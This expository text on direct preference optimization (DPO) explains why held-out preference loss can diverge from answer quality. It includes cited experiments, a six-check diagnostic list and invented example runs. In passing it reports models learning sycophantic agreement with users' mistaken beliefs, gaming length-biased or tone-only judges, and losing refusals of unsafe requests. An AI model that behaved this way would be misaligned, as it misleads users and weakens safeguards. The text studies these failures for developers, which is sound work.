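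Preference labels can be an indirect measure of answer quality, as in the datasets that Chen and colleagues used. In Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit posts, an answer counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other but received more upvotes. In the Stack Exchange data, the label depends on upvotes and on whether the site marked the answer as selected. A joke can earn upvotes on Reddit, and a model that predicts those upvotes perfectly will rank the joke as the better answer.

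Favouring longer answers is the best-known fault of this kind. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in 65 percent of pairs. A model whose margins depend only on which answer is longer can then reach a pair accuracy of 65 percent and a held-out loss of 0.647. It would do about as well on new pairs from the same source, but it may write longer answers that are no more useful.

Judges of generated answers can also favor longer ones. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, a GPT-4 model judged answers from models trained with different preference methods. A model trained with contrastive preference optimization won 18.9 percent of its comparisons and one trained with RRHF won 15.5 percent, but the first model's answers were 19 percent longer. After a correction for length, the win rates were 16.0 and 16.4 percent. Chen and colleagues add that many language-model judges fail to notice when an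 answer violates the instructions.

Held-out loss can also be misleading when raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Suppose that in 10 percent of held-out pairs the user states a mistaken belief, and one answer agrees with it while the other corrects it. Raters choose the agreeable answer 70 percent of the time, but the developers want the correction. A model that matches the raters exactly has a loss of 0.611 on these pairs. A model that instead gives the correction a 70 percent chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.950, which raises its average over the whole validation set by 0.034. That increase would count against the model the developers want in early stopping or a search over beta.

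Asking the same raters to judge generated answers would lead to the same result, since they would prefer the agreeable answer 70 percent of the time. More labels from those raters would only measure that preference more precisely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that their method may amplify biases in the data because it enforces the labels more strictly than DPO does.

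## Experiments that tracked loss and answer quality together

The three-answer examples prove that a lower held-out loss can go with worse answers, but they can't show how often this happens when developers train a language model. To find out, researchers save several checkpoints from a run and measure the preference loss and the quality of the generated answers at each one. A developer who relies on the loss will train for too long if it is still falling when the answers begin to get worse, and will stop too soon if it starts to rise while the answers are still improving.

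### Falling loss and a falling win rate

Chen and colleagues tracked both loss and answer quality while training the open model Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF. They used half of the dataset's test pairs to choose the learning rate, batch size and beta. At checkpoints up to the one with the lowest validation loss, the model wrote 500 answers to training prompts, and GPT-4 judged them against the reference model's answers.

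Early in the run, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Then win rate began to fall while ranking accuracy kept rising. Training loss and test loss were both still falling at that point.

All of this happened within a single epoch, so the model had seen each pair at most once and could not have memorized pairs through repetition. The run would have looked healthy on a plot of the two losses. An early-stopping rule based on validation loss would not have stopped the run, and would have returned the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which came after the win rate peaked.

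With 500 answers, a win rate near 50 percent has a 95 percent interval of about ±4 points, so a small dip between two neighbouring checkpoints could be chance. A second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues varied the influence of the reference model, gives the pattern more support. With $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the preferred answer's lead in log-likelihood under the trained model and the reference model, they replaced DPO's margin with

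$$\beta\,\big(\Delta_\theta - \gamma\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model from the loss. Pythia 2.8B was trained for five epochs at each of nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2, and the best models from each run were compared. At values of 1.25 and above, just higher than in ordinary DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction.

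Chen and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy predicts the win rate fairly well while the model's weights are close to those of the reference model, but poorly once they move further away. They speculate that widening the margins when the weights are far from the reference model's damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. The win-rate experiments cover one model size and one dataset.

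### Which pairs account for the falling loss

Chen and colleagues examined which training pairs account for the fall in loss. They trained Pythia 2.8B for five epochs and sorted 1,000 randomly chosen training pairs by whether the reference model and the current model ranked them correctly. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model misranked. Most of the growth in the margins came from pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had started to rise. Runs with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds for each model, supported the main result.

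One of their training pairs illustrates the difference. A user asks about VPN services and says he will check a review site. The preferred answer is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-likelihood was 458 nats higher for the rejected answer. At a beta of 0.1, a correct ranking would need a margin of about 46, which corresponds to a loss of about $10^{-20}$. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the pair's loss averaged 3.05 over three seeds. That corresponds to a margin of −3, so training had moved this pair in the wrong direction.

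The other pair answers a question about holidays in Austria. The reference model favoured the rejected answer by only 0.28 nats, and the pair's loss fell to 0.19, low enough for a correct ranking. The average loss therefore combines easy pairs that need only a small shift with pairs that DPO is very unlikely to correct. The hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones.

Released models show equally little change in ranking accuracy. On 1,000 test pairs from HH-RLHF, Tülu 2 7B had a ranking accuracy of 46.7 percent before DPO and 46.1 percent after. For Zephyr 7B, the figures were 46.2 and 46.5 percent. The standard error of each figure is about 1.6 points.

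The late improvement in ranking accuracy does not justify training past the lowest validation loss. In the one-epoch run, the win rate was already falling while ranking accuracy rose. A developer who used ranking accuracy instead of validation loss to decide when to stop would train even longer and probably get worse answers.

### Over-optimization before the end of the first epoch

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared 63 training runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit TL;DR, a summarization dataset, using three losses: DPO, IPO and the hinge loss of a method called SLiC. They tried seven values of beta for each combination of model and loss. Each run lasted one epoch and had four intermediate checkpoints. For a set of evaluation prompts, GPT-4 compared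 the generated summaries with those in the dataset.

Under all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence from the reference model up to a point and then fell. In runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model with a weak KL constraint, the best checkpoint usually came only a quarter of the way through the epoch. After that, the KL divergence kept growing and the summaries got worse, even though the model was still training on new pairs.

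To describe the curve, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is quality, measured by win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. If the constants put the peak at a KL divergence of 16, for instance, the formula gives 85 percent of the peak value at a divergence of 4 and 61 percent at 64. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the results support a hump-shaped curve but not this formula in particular.

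Developers can log the KL divergence during training, but they can't tell from it where the peak is, because $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the method. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model at the same settings and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The largest model over-optimized less. With IPO, it showed little or no over-optimization, which fits the argument that a finite target for the margin limits over-optimization.

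Rafailov and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length, and the model still over-optimized, possibly more than before. Answer length therefore did not fully explain the over-optimization. They also measured how well the length of a generated answer predicted its gain in log-likelihood over the reference model. Length predicted the gain better for the smallest model and in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features of the data when it has little capacity or little freedom to move away from the reference model.

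As held-out preferred answers lost likelihood, the win rate first rose and then fell, as it did with increasing KL divergence. Shi and colleagues likewise found their best checkpoints in the middle of the likelihood range. Rafailov and colleagues call some loss of likelihood necessary for improvement, but their plots show only that the two occurred together. Some association is expected, because a model that hasn't moved away from the reference model has neither lost likelihood nor improved.

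### Loss and pair accuracy across many runs

The same study plotted the loss and the pair accuracy of each checkpoint against its win rate. Under DPO and SLiC, pair accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. Under IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among checkpoints of the same size, accuracy and win rate had no visible relation. The results for the loss were similar.

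A developer who has already chosen a model can't use the differences between model sizes. They need to decide which checkpoint or beta to keep, and the two metrics gave almost no information about that choice.

The evidence on the loss has two weaknesses. First, Rafailov and colleagues describe the plotted values as training statistics, so they are not validation losses. This matters less here than it would in a longer run, because the usual training curve is close to a loss on new pairs during the first epoch. The second and more serious weakness is that the plots combine runs with seven values of beta, and the size of the DPO loss depends on beta. If the preferred answer has gained 10 nats relative to the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.007 at a beta of 0.5. Pooling such runs could hide a relation that exists within each one.

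Pair accuracy doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a margin by a different positive beta doesn't change its sign. Pair accuracy's failure to predict the win rate is therefore the stronger result. It also means that correcting the loss for overconfidence would not have made it a good guide to answer quality in these runs.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that many models fit a finite set of pairs equally well, and some of these models give high probability to answers outside the data. They reproduced the effect in a small artificial task where a recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step. The dataset contained a single preference between two sequences of actions. After supervised training on the preferred sequence, training with each of the three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data and made both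 sequences in the pair less likely.

### Rising loss and better answers

Barla and colleagues found the opposite disagreement. They trained models with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback as the baseline for PEPO, their ensemble method, starting from SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. For each prompt in this dataset, GPT-4 had scored four answers from different models. The highest-scoring answer was used as the preferred answer, and one of the other three as the rejected answer. The runs used LoRA, a beta of 0.1 and 64 pairs per update.

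After every epoch, the researchers computed the loss on a validation split and had the model answer the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. Llama 3 70B Instruct judged each answer against the one the model gave before preference training.

Barla and colleagues report that higher validation losses went with better win rates, and that early stopping on the loss generally selected an inferior checkpoint. But the win rate under DPO rose only for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly on every model they tested, so training to the end of a long run would also have missed the best checkpoint.

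Excess confidence could produce this pattern. Applying the rescaling test to the two checkpoints would show how much of the increase in loss comes from excess confidence, but it would not explain the later fall in the win rate.

The running times in Barla and colleagues' appendix suggest that developers could use early stopping on the win rate, although Barla and colleagues also argue that it is no alternative because developers can't monitor the quality of generated answers during training. One epoch of training the 8-billion-parameter model on the full dataset took 3.6 hours. Generating and judging a full set of answers took about half an hour on one GPU, even with the slower sampling that their ensemble method needs. Evaluating after each epoch would thus have added roughly 14 percent to the running time. It is inconvenient because developers need a judge and a set of prompts, which a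 standard early-stopping rule doesn't use.

Barla and colleagues used the same 805 prompts to identify each method's best epoch and to measure the win rate they report for it, so selection has probably inflated these win rates slightly. All runs used a single random seed, so it is unknown how much results vary between repeated runs.

It isn't clear why the validation loss erred in one direction in this experiment and in the other in the experiment on Pythia 2.8B. The two experiments differ in model size, the source of the labels, the judge, and the use of LoRA, any of which could matter. Their measurement intervals also differ. A plot with one point per epoch would miss a peak in win rate early in the first epoch, as occurred in many of the summarization runs. Given these conflicting results, a developer can't assume that the validation loss always errs in the same direction.

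### Sixteen runs on 161 pairs

Most of these datasets have tens of thousands of pairs. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) worked at the scale of a small private project and used a more recent model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model acts as a customer-service agent in τ²-bench, a set of 375 simulated tasks for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. It talks to a simulated customer and calls software tools, for example to change a booking. A program checks whether the task ended in the correct state, so the quality measure doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

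Tang built the pairs by comparing the model's successful and failed attempts at the same task and finding the point where they took different actions. The action from the successful attempt became the preferred answer, and the action from the failed one the rejected answer. This yielded 161 pairs, which Tang split by task into training and validation sets. The 16 DPO configurations used four values of beta, three learning rates and between 60 and 200 steps.

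The table lists the three configurations the paper reports in detail. The gain of the rejected answers is the gain of the preferred answers minus the margin.

| Run | Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Gain of preferred answers | Gain of rejected answers | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (deployed) | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | −2.80 | 2.83 | 93% |
| B | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | −4.21 | 3.93 | 91% |
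| C | 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | −6.21 | 5.05 | 94% |

Run A had the highest average task reward of the 16 runs. The reward on banking tasks was 0.01 in run B, compared with 0.07 in run A, or one solved task instead of about seven. In run C, the model lost much of its earlier ability on airline and shop tasks. Choosing by margin or accuracy would have favored run C. Ranking by the gain of the preferred answers would have put the three runs in the right order.

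Runs A and B differ only in the number of steps, so they give the cleanest comparison. With eight pairs per update, 100 steps is about five passes through the 161 pairs, and 150 steps is more than seven. The margin grew by 1.10 during the extra steps, but only because the rejected answers' scores fell by 1.41 while the preferred answers' scores fell by 0.31. Run C also had a higher learning rate and a lower beta, so its worse result can't be attributed to one setting.

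The size of these changes is uncertain because the software may have multiplied the values by beta, as Hugging Face's does. If it followed the paper's formula instead, the preferred answers in run C lost 1.16 nats on average, which leaves a typical answer about 31 percent as likely as before. If it did multiply by beta, they lost 7.7 nats, and a typical answer became more than two thousand times less likely. The advice is based on the sign of the change, which is the same in both cases.

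Tang concludes that a positive gain on the preferred answers was the most informative sign of a healthy checkpoint in these runs. This seems to conflict with the summarization results, where the win rate improved while preferred answers lost likelihood. The tasks may explain the difference. A summary can be good in many wordings, so a model can lose probability on one and gain it on others, whereas few tool calls are correct at a given point in a booking. The preferred actions also came from the model's own successful attempts, so a fall in their likelihood means the model is becoming less likely to do something that worked. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that higher likelihoods went with better scores on factual questions but not with better open-ended answers.

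The rule about positive gains is based on one model and one benchmark, and the paper doesn't specify whether the values in the table come from training or validation pairs. The pairs also came from the same tasks that were used to choose run A and later to evaluate it.

DPO raised the average reward only slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355. It improved the results on 40 airline and shop tasks and worsened them on 25. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time.

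### Failures outside the preference pairs

The tool-calling study also found failures that no loss on the pairs could reveal. In deployment, the agent received a planning prompt with advice on the order of tool calls. An earlier version of the training pairs left this prompt out, and the average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296 after DPO. Validation pairs made in the same way would also have lacked the prompt, so their loss would not have measured the model under deployment conditions. In the later version, Tang included the prompt and also removed pairs whose labels conflicted with the benchmark's record of correct actions, which were between 12 and 57 percent of the candidates in each area. The missing prompt may therefore account for only part of the difference between the two versions.

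The agent failed for a different reason on the telephone tasks. In about half of the attempts, it spent all 50 steps looking up information and never acted. When it did act, it was almost always right. The pairs compare actions at the point where a good and a bad attempt diverge, so the agent could learn little from them about attempts that never reached an action. The reward on these tasks stayed between 0.465 and 0.480, with or without DPO. A lower loss on held-out pairs could have correctly measured what the pairs cover without reflecting the main reason for failure.

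### Where the measures agreed

Loss and answer quality agreed most often when the trained model was close to the reference model. In the Pythia 2.8B run, test loss, ranking accuracy and win rate all improved at the start. Giving the reference model more influence kept ranking accuracy and win rate moving in the same direction for longer. In the summarization runs, the largest model trained with IPO stayed close to the reference model and barely over-optimized.

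Developers therefore have most reason to trust the validation loss in a short run with a strong restraint on how far the model moves from its starting point. But the distance at which validation loss and answer quality diverged varied with the model, the loss function and beta, and in each study the researchers found it only by judging generated answers. The trained models in these comparisons also had at most 9 billion parameters, except for Shi and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model. Larger models over-optimized less in the summarization study, but that trend covers only three sizes.

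The table combines these results with two from earlier sections and groups them by the mistake a developer would make by relying on the pair metrics.

| Study | Model and pairs | Measure of quality | What the pair metrics did | What the answers did | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF | GPT-4, 500 answers | Training and test loss fell | Win rate rose, then fell | Training too long |
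| Razin and colleagues | Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refusal prompts | Refusal rate | Training loss fell | Refusals of unsafe requests fell | Training too long |
| Tang | Qwen3.5-9B, 161 pairs | Task reward | Margin grew, accuracy stayed above 90% | Reward collapsed in some areas | Training too long |
| Barla and colleagues | 7B and 8B models, UltraFeedback | Llama 3 70B, 805 prompts | Validation loss was above its minimum | Win rate reached its peak | Stopping at the wrong epoch |
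| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 1B to 6.9B, TL;DR | GPT-4 | Loss and accuracy varied between runs | Win rate had little relation to either within a model size | Choosing almost at random |
| Shi and colleagues | Cohere 7B and 35B | Reward model, 433 prompts | Likelihood of preferred answers fell moderately | Win probability was usually highest | Rejecting good checkpoints |
| Chen and colleagues, start of the run | Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF | GPT-4, 500 answers | Test loss fell, ranking accuracy rose | Win rate rose | None |

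## How to tell overfitting from a mismatched objective

If validation loss has risen, the model may have overfitted its training pairs, or it may only have become too confident. The model may also be writing worse answers while validation loss is still falling. Six checks help developers tell these cases apart. Checks 1 to 4 use existing pairs and checkpoints, while checks 5 and 6 require new answers and new judgements.

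### Six checks, cheapest first

1. Measure both losses again at the same checkpoint. Load the saved weights, turn dropout off, and run the training and validation pairs through one script with the same beta, reference model and length limit. The limit matters because the DPO loss sums over tokens. Barla and colleagues, for example, cut sequences at 1,024 tokens, and a script without that limit would give different losses on long answers. To test the script, put the reference model in place of the trained one. The DPO loss should be 0.693 on both sets.

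2. Split the total loss into its terms. Compute the preference loss and the SFT loss separately on each set, and compare each validation loss with its own training loss. In Together AI's settings, the weight of the SFT term is called `rpo_alpha` and is zero by default, so developers who haven't changed it can skip this check.

3. Compare pair accuracy with the preference loss. If held-out accuracy falls, the predictions have become worse. If it holds steady while the loss rises, the rescaling test shows how much of the rise comes from confidence.

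4. Plot the log-likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers separately. If preferred answers become more likely on training pairs and less likely on validation pairs, the model is probably memorizing wordings. If they become less likely on both sets while the preference loss improves, the cause is displacement.

5. Generate answers at several checkpoints and judge them. Three checkpoints are a sensible minimum: an early one, the one with the lowest validation loss, and the last. The prompts should be the same each time and come from the same source as the validation pairs. Otherwise a falling win rate may only mean that the training doesn't carry over to a different kind of prompt.

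6. Label fresh pairs from the model's own answers. Sample two answers to each prompt from one checkpoint, ask the original raters to choose between them, and compute pair accuracy on the result. If the model scores 71 percent on the old validation pairs and 52 percent on the new ones, it may be good at comparing answers that it no longer writes. Two answers from one model are often close in quality, which also lowers accuracy, so the developers need the same measurement at an early checkpoint for comparison.

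### What each cause looks like

| Cause | What the developers would see | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Training accuracy nears 100 percent while held-out accuracy falls | Held-out accuracy holds steady on enough pairs to detect a fall |
| Excess confidence | Held-out loss rises, accuracy holds steady and margins grow | Shrinking all the margins by a constant doesn't lower the held-out loss |
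| Displacement | Preference loss improves while preferred answers lose likelihood | Preferred answers keep or gain likelihood |
| SFT dominance | The total follows the SFT loss, whatever the preference loss does | Removing the SFT term leaves the shape of the total curve unchanged |
| Split fault | The gap depends on topic, source or answer length | New runs on several random splits by prompt show the same gap |
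| Objective mismatch | Held-out loss and accuracy improve while generated answers get worse | Judged answers improve whenever the held-out loss does |

Several of these causes can occur together, and ruling one out doesn't prove another. In the same run, a model can memorize its training pairs, become overconfident and assign lower likelihoods to preferred answers. A mismatched objective can also make its answers worse from step 30, for example, before it starts to overfit at step 60. Displacement is a change in likelihoods, so it may do no harm.

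Ordinary-looking code can produce a faulty data split. In the worked DPO example in OpenAI's guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a model writes 49 related questions for each of ten customer-service questions. The code lists the ten originals first, then the related questions, grouped by original. Without shuffling, it uses the first 400 pairs for training, the next 50 for validation and the last 50 for testing. As a result, 48 of the 50 validation prompts derive from a question about payment methods, and 49 of the 50 test prompts derive from one about faster shipping.

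Keeping related questions in one set is good practice, but here nearly the whole validation set is about payments. A high validation loss could mean either that the model has overfitted or that payment questions are unusual. Using more starting questions, with several in each set, would remove the ambiguity.

### Three invented runs

The numbers in the next table are invented. In each run, the developers compare an early checkpoint with a late one on the same 150 held-out pairs and the same 200 judged prompts. The win rate is against a fixed comparison model.

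| Run | Pair accuracy | Held-out preference loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% → 60% | 0.62 → 0.85 | 58% → 49% |
| B | 71% → 71% | 0.62 → 0.95 | 55% → 58% |
| C | 71% → 73% | 0.62 → 0.57 | 57% → 48% |

Run A looks like overfitting. The number of correct pairs falls from 107 to 90 out of 150. If 27 pairs changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the paired interval around the 11-point drop is about ±8 points. A split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely, so 150 pairs are enough to establish that the predictions got worse.

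Confidence also contributes to the higher loss in run A. If all margins at a checkpoint were the same size, rescaling them could reduce the loss to at best 0.60 at the early checkpoint and 0.67 at the late one. About 0.07 of the 0.23 increase would then come from worse predictions and the rest from larger margins.

The evidence on run A's answers is weaker. The model wins 116 of 200 comparisons at the early checkpoint and 98 at the late one. The interval around this 9-point drop excludes zero only if fewer than about 86 of the 200 verdicts changed between checkpoints. Even a clear drop wouldn't prove that memorization was the cause, because a mismatched objective could also lower the win rate.

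Excess confidence is the most likely explanation for run B. If the margins are equal in size and the same pairs are right at both checkpoints, the 0.33 rise in loss has an interval of about ±0.19, so the rise is real. Measured accuracy stayed steady, but a small decline is still possible. If eight pairs went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, the interval on the change in accuracy is ±5 points.

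Run B's win rate rose by 3 points, but if 60 verdicts changed, the true change could be anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 11. The developers would need about 1,300 prompts to confirm a gain of 3. They can conclude that the large rise in loss did not come with a large fall in quality, but not that the late checkpoint is better than the early one, which has probably moved less from the reference model.

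Run C's results are consistent with a mismatched objective. The loss fell by 0.05, and the interval for that change excludes zero only if the changes on individual pairs have a standard deviation below about 0.31. The diagnosis doesn't require proof that the loss fell, only that the model's answers got worse while its label predictions didn't get clearly worse.

The diagnosis of run C therefore depends on the win rate, and a 9-point drop on 200 prompts is again borderline. A more sensitive test is to show the judge the early and late checkpoints' answers side by side and count how often the late one wins. If the checkpoints were equally good, the late one would win 85 or fewer of 200 comparisons, or 115 or more, about 4 percent of the time.

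If the developers picked the early checkpoint for its high win rate, part of that 57 percent may be luck, so they should use new prompts for this comparison. If the result holds up, it shows that the answers got worse by the judge's standard, but not whether the problem lies in the pairs, the raters' preferences or the judge.

### Using new pairs as a test

Changing the data and retraining gives better evidence about the cause than rereading the same curves. The two most useful changes are adding pairs from the original source and adding pairs written by the current model.

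If run A has memorized its pairs, more pairs from the same source should narrow the gap and reduce the fall in held-out accuracy. The developers should keep the number of updates, the learning rate and beta the same, so that only the amount of repetition changes. If they have no more pairs, they can train on half of their existing pairs and see whether accuracy falls sooner. In run C, more pairs from the same source should help less, because the model already predicts those labels better than before.

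For run C, adding pairs from the current model is the more promising change. The developers sample answers from the checkpoint, have the original raters label them, and resume training. If the model has begun to write bad answers that the old pairs never included, the new pairs will contain them. To test this fairly, the developers add 300 new pairs from the old source to one run and 300 pairs from the model to another. If the second run ends with a clearly higher win rate, the old pairs were probably missing important kinds of answers.

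Neither test fully separates overfitting from a mismatched objective. More pairs from the old source also cover more kinds of answers, so they can reduce some mismatches. Pairs from the current model don't help if the raters reward the wrong thing, since the same raters will label them. Training results also vary between runs, so each version needs more than one random seed.

The current model may also write answers too poor to learn from. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback or on pairs that the models wrote themselves. PairRM, a model that compares answers, labelled both kinds of pair. The table shows the change in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length. Its last column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own answers to the existing ones before that round of training.

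| Starting model | Change with existing pairs | Change with own pairs | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr 7B after a round on existing pairs | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |

Training on pairs of a model's own answers worked better when those answers already beat the dataset's. Sun and colleagues turn this into a check developers can run before training. For each prompt, they take two answers from the model and two from the dataset, and the judge compares each model answer with each dataset answer. If the model's answers win more than half of these comparisons, they use the model's own pairs. (The paper's caption gives the opposite fraction, but only this reading fits its algorithm and results.) The rule failed in one case, after Zephyr had trained for a round on its own pairs.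 Its answers won 58 percent of the comparisons, but the dataset's pairs still helped it more.

If a weak model doesn't improve on its own pairs, that isn't evidence against a mismatch. The kind of task also matters. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that pairs from the current model help mostly on tasks with objectively right answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. It reports results that support this. Pairs from the current model could therefore fail to help a brand-voice project even if its old pairs cover the wrong answers.

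The preferred answer in each new pair should be the one that wins a comparison, regardless of which model wrote it. *InCo-DPO* (2025) tested always labeling a stronger model's answer as preferred and the trained model's own answer as rejected, dropping pairs in which a reward model scored the stronger model's answer lower. This still did worse than training on pairs written entirely by the trained model. The paper attributes the result to always rejecting the trained model's answers, even though some of them are better than the stronger model's.

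Collecting labels continuously during training is expensive. For a diagnostic test, it is enough to generate one batch of answers before training starts or resumes and mix the resulting pairs with the existing ones, a cheaper option that Pan and colleagues describe.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedy for memorization is more prompts, fewer passes over the data or an earlier checkpoint. More answers to the same prompts may help little, as Feng and Yang found with their sonnets. If the split between training and validation data is faulty, the remedy is a new split and a new run from the starting model, because the current model has already trained on some pairs that the new split would hold back.

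Excess confidence may not need fixing. If the generated answers are still good, as they may be in run B, the developers can keep the model and stop choosing checkpoints by loss. If the answers get worse, the developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, raise beta or use a loss with a finite target.

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) selects the checkpoint with the largest share of positive margins on the validation pairs, whatever the size of those margins. It first divides each answer's log-likelihood by its number of tokens, which can change a margin's sign. Suppose the log-likelihood of a 100-token preferred answer falls by 5 nats and that of a 20-token rejected answer falls by 2. The summed margin is negative, but the preferred answer lost 0.05 nats per token and the rejected one lost 0.10, so the pair counts as correct.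 This rule would not penalize run B for its larger margins. In run C, it would probably select the worse checkpoint, because pair accuracy rose.

If displacement does harm, developers can add an SFT term, use a loss such as DPOP, or remove pairs whose two answers are very similar. If the SFT term dominates, they can check whether the software sums or averages it over tokens, then lower its weight. Adding an SFT term and lowering its weight have opposite effects, so developers who change the weight should track the SFT and preference losses separately.

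The remedy for a mismatch depends on its cause. If the preference pairs don't include the kinds of answers the model now writes, new pairs built from the model's own answers can fill the gap. If raters reward flattery or length, they need new instructions, and the old pairs need new labels.

The mismatch can also come from the reference model. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, studied distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. These models tend to lose rare behaviours, which DPO then has trouble restoring. The cause resembles the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues described, in which a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks before the model ranks the two answers correctly.

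Cha and Cho say that pairs like this get almost no training. That overstates the problem at the start of a run, when every pair has the same weight, but it is accurate later if the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. In their experiments with SmolLM2 models, preference training after distillation gave substantially lower rewards than preference training before it. The remedy is to train the larger model on the preferences first and distil it afterwards. Using more pairs or stopping at a different step wouldn't fix a reference model that almost never produces the desired behaviour.

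Developers could instead train directly on the win rate, which removes the mismatch in theory. Zhang and Ranganath tried this with Pythia 2.8B in 72 combinations of dataset, objective, preference model and penalty strength. Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34 to 70 percent, and no version of the objective was consistently best. Even training with a perfect preference model, the same one that judged the results, did not reliably improve win rates. How well a run minimized its training loss predicted the win rate better than any of these choices. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running several seeds and, for DPO, choosing checkpoints by something other than the loss.

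### What can go wrong with the win rate

Check 5 assumes that the judge is right often enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a model used as a judge by two rates, which developers estimate on cases that humans have also labelled. Applied to wins, the sensitivity $q_1$ is the chance that the judge recognizes a real win, and the specificity $q_0$ is the chance that it recognizes a real loss. If the true win rate is $\theta$, the judge reports on average

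$$w = q_1\,\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

The measured difference between two checkpoints is therefore the true difference multiplied by $q_1 + q_0 - 1$. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, this factor is 0.6, so a true drop of 15 points appears as a drop of 9. The developers can divide by 0.6 to correct the estimate, but this widens the interval in the same proportion. The sensitivity and specificity are also uncertain, and the paper's intervals account for errors in both the test sample and the human-labelled sample.

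Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with a human measures agreement, not correctness. Suppose a judge is right 85 percent of the time and a human rater 90 percent, their errors are unrelated, and wins and losses are equally common. They then agree only 78 percent of the time, so using agreement as the judge's accuracy makes the correction overstate the drop. If both favour long answers, their errors are related, and agreement can be higher than the judge's true accuracy.

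This correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for both checkpoints. A judge that favours longer answers breaks that assumption if answers get longer during training, so the human-labelled cases should include answers from each checkpoint.

Correcting for length can reverse the order of two models, as it did in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, or turn an apparent drop in win rate into a gain. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on existing pairs made its answers 17 percent shorter. Its raw win rate fell from 24.5 to 22.9 percent, while its length-corrected win rate rose from 24.6 to 27.7 percent. A correction can also remove a real advantage if answers are longer because they are more complete, so developers should report both win rates along with the average length.

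When a model does the judging, testing three checkpoints on 200 prompts each takes less than an hour, or about 19 minutes per checkpoint. This estimate uses the speed that Barla and colleagues measured on an A100, a common data-centre GPU. Human raters would have to make 600 comparisons for the same test. A reasonable compromise is to have a model judge all the answers and humans check a random sample from each checkpoint.

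Developers can also overfit to the judge. If they try many checkpoints and settings and keep the one the judge scores highest, its score will be inflated partly by chance and partly by the judge's biases. Testing on new prompts corrects for chance, but only a different judge or human raters can show whether the model fits the first judge's biases.

OpenAI's guide gives an example of a narrow judge. A support assistant is trained to be friendly and enthusiastic, and GPT-4.1 scores its replies from 0 to 4. The top score requires several upbeat phrases, emojis or exclamations, along with empathy and proactive help. The scoring instructions don't include a check for correct information. After DPO, the average score rose by 0.45 from about 2.5, which is evidence of a friendlier tone but not of more accurate replies.

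Behaviours such as refusing unsafe requests, stating facts correctly and correcting a user's mistaken belief therefore need their own tests, because an average over ordinary prompts will miss a rare failure. If a problem arises on 2 percent of prompts, a set of 200 contains about four examples. Even if the model makes no such error in 200 answers, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent. Prompts written to provoke the behaviour give much more information for the same number of judgements.

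### When stopping on the validation loss is enough

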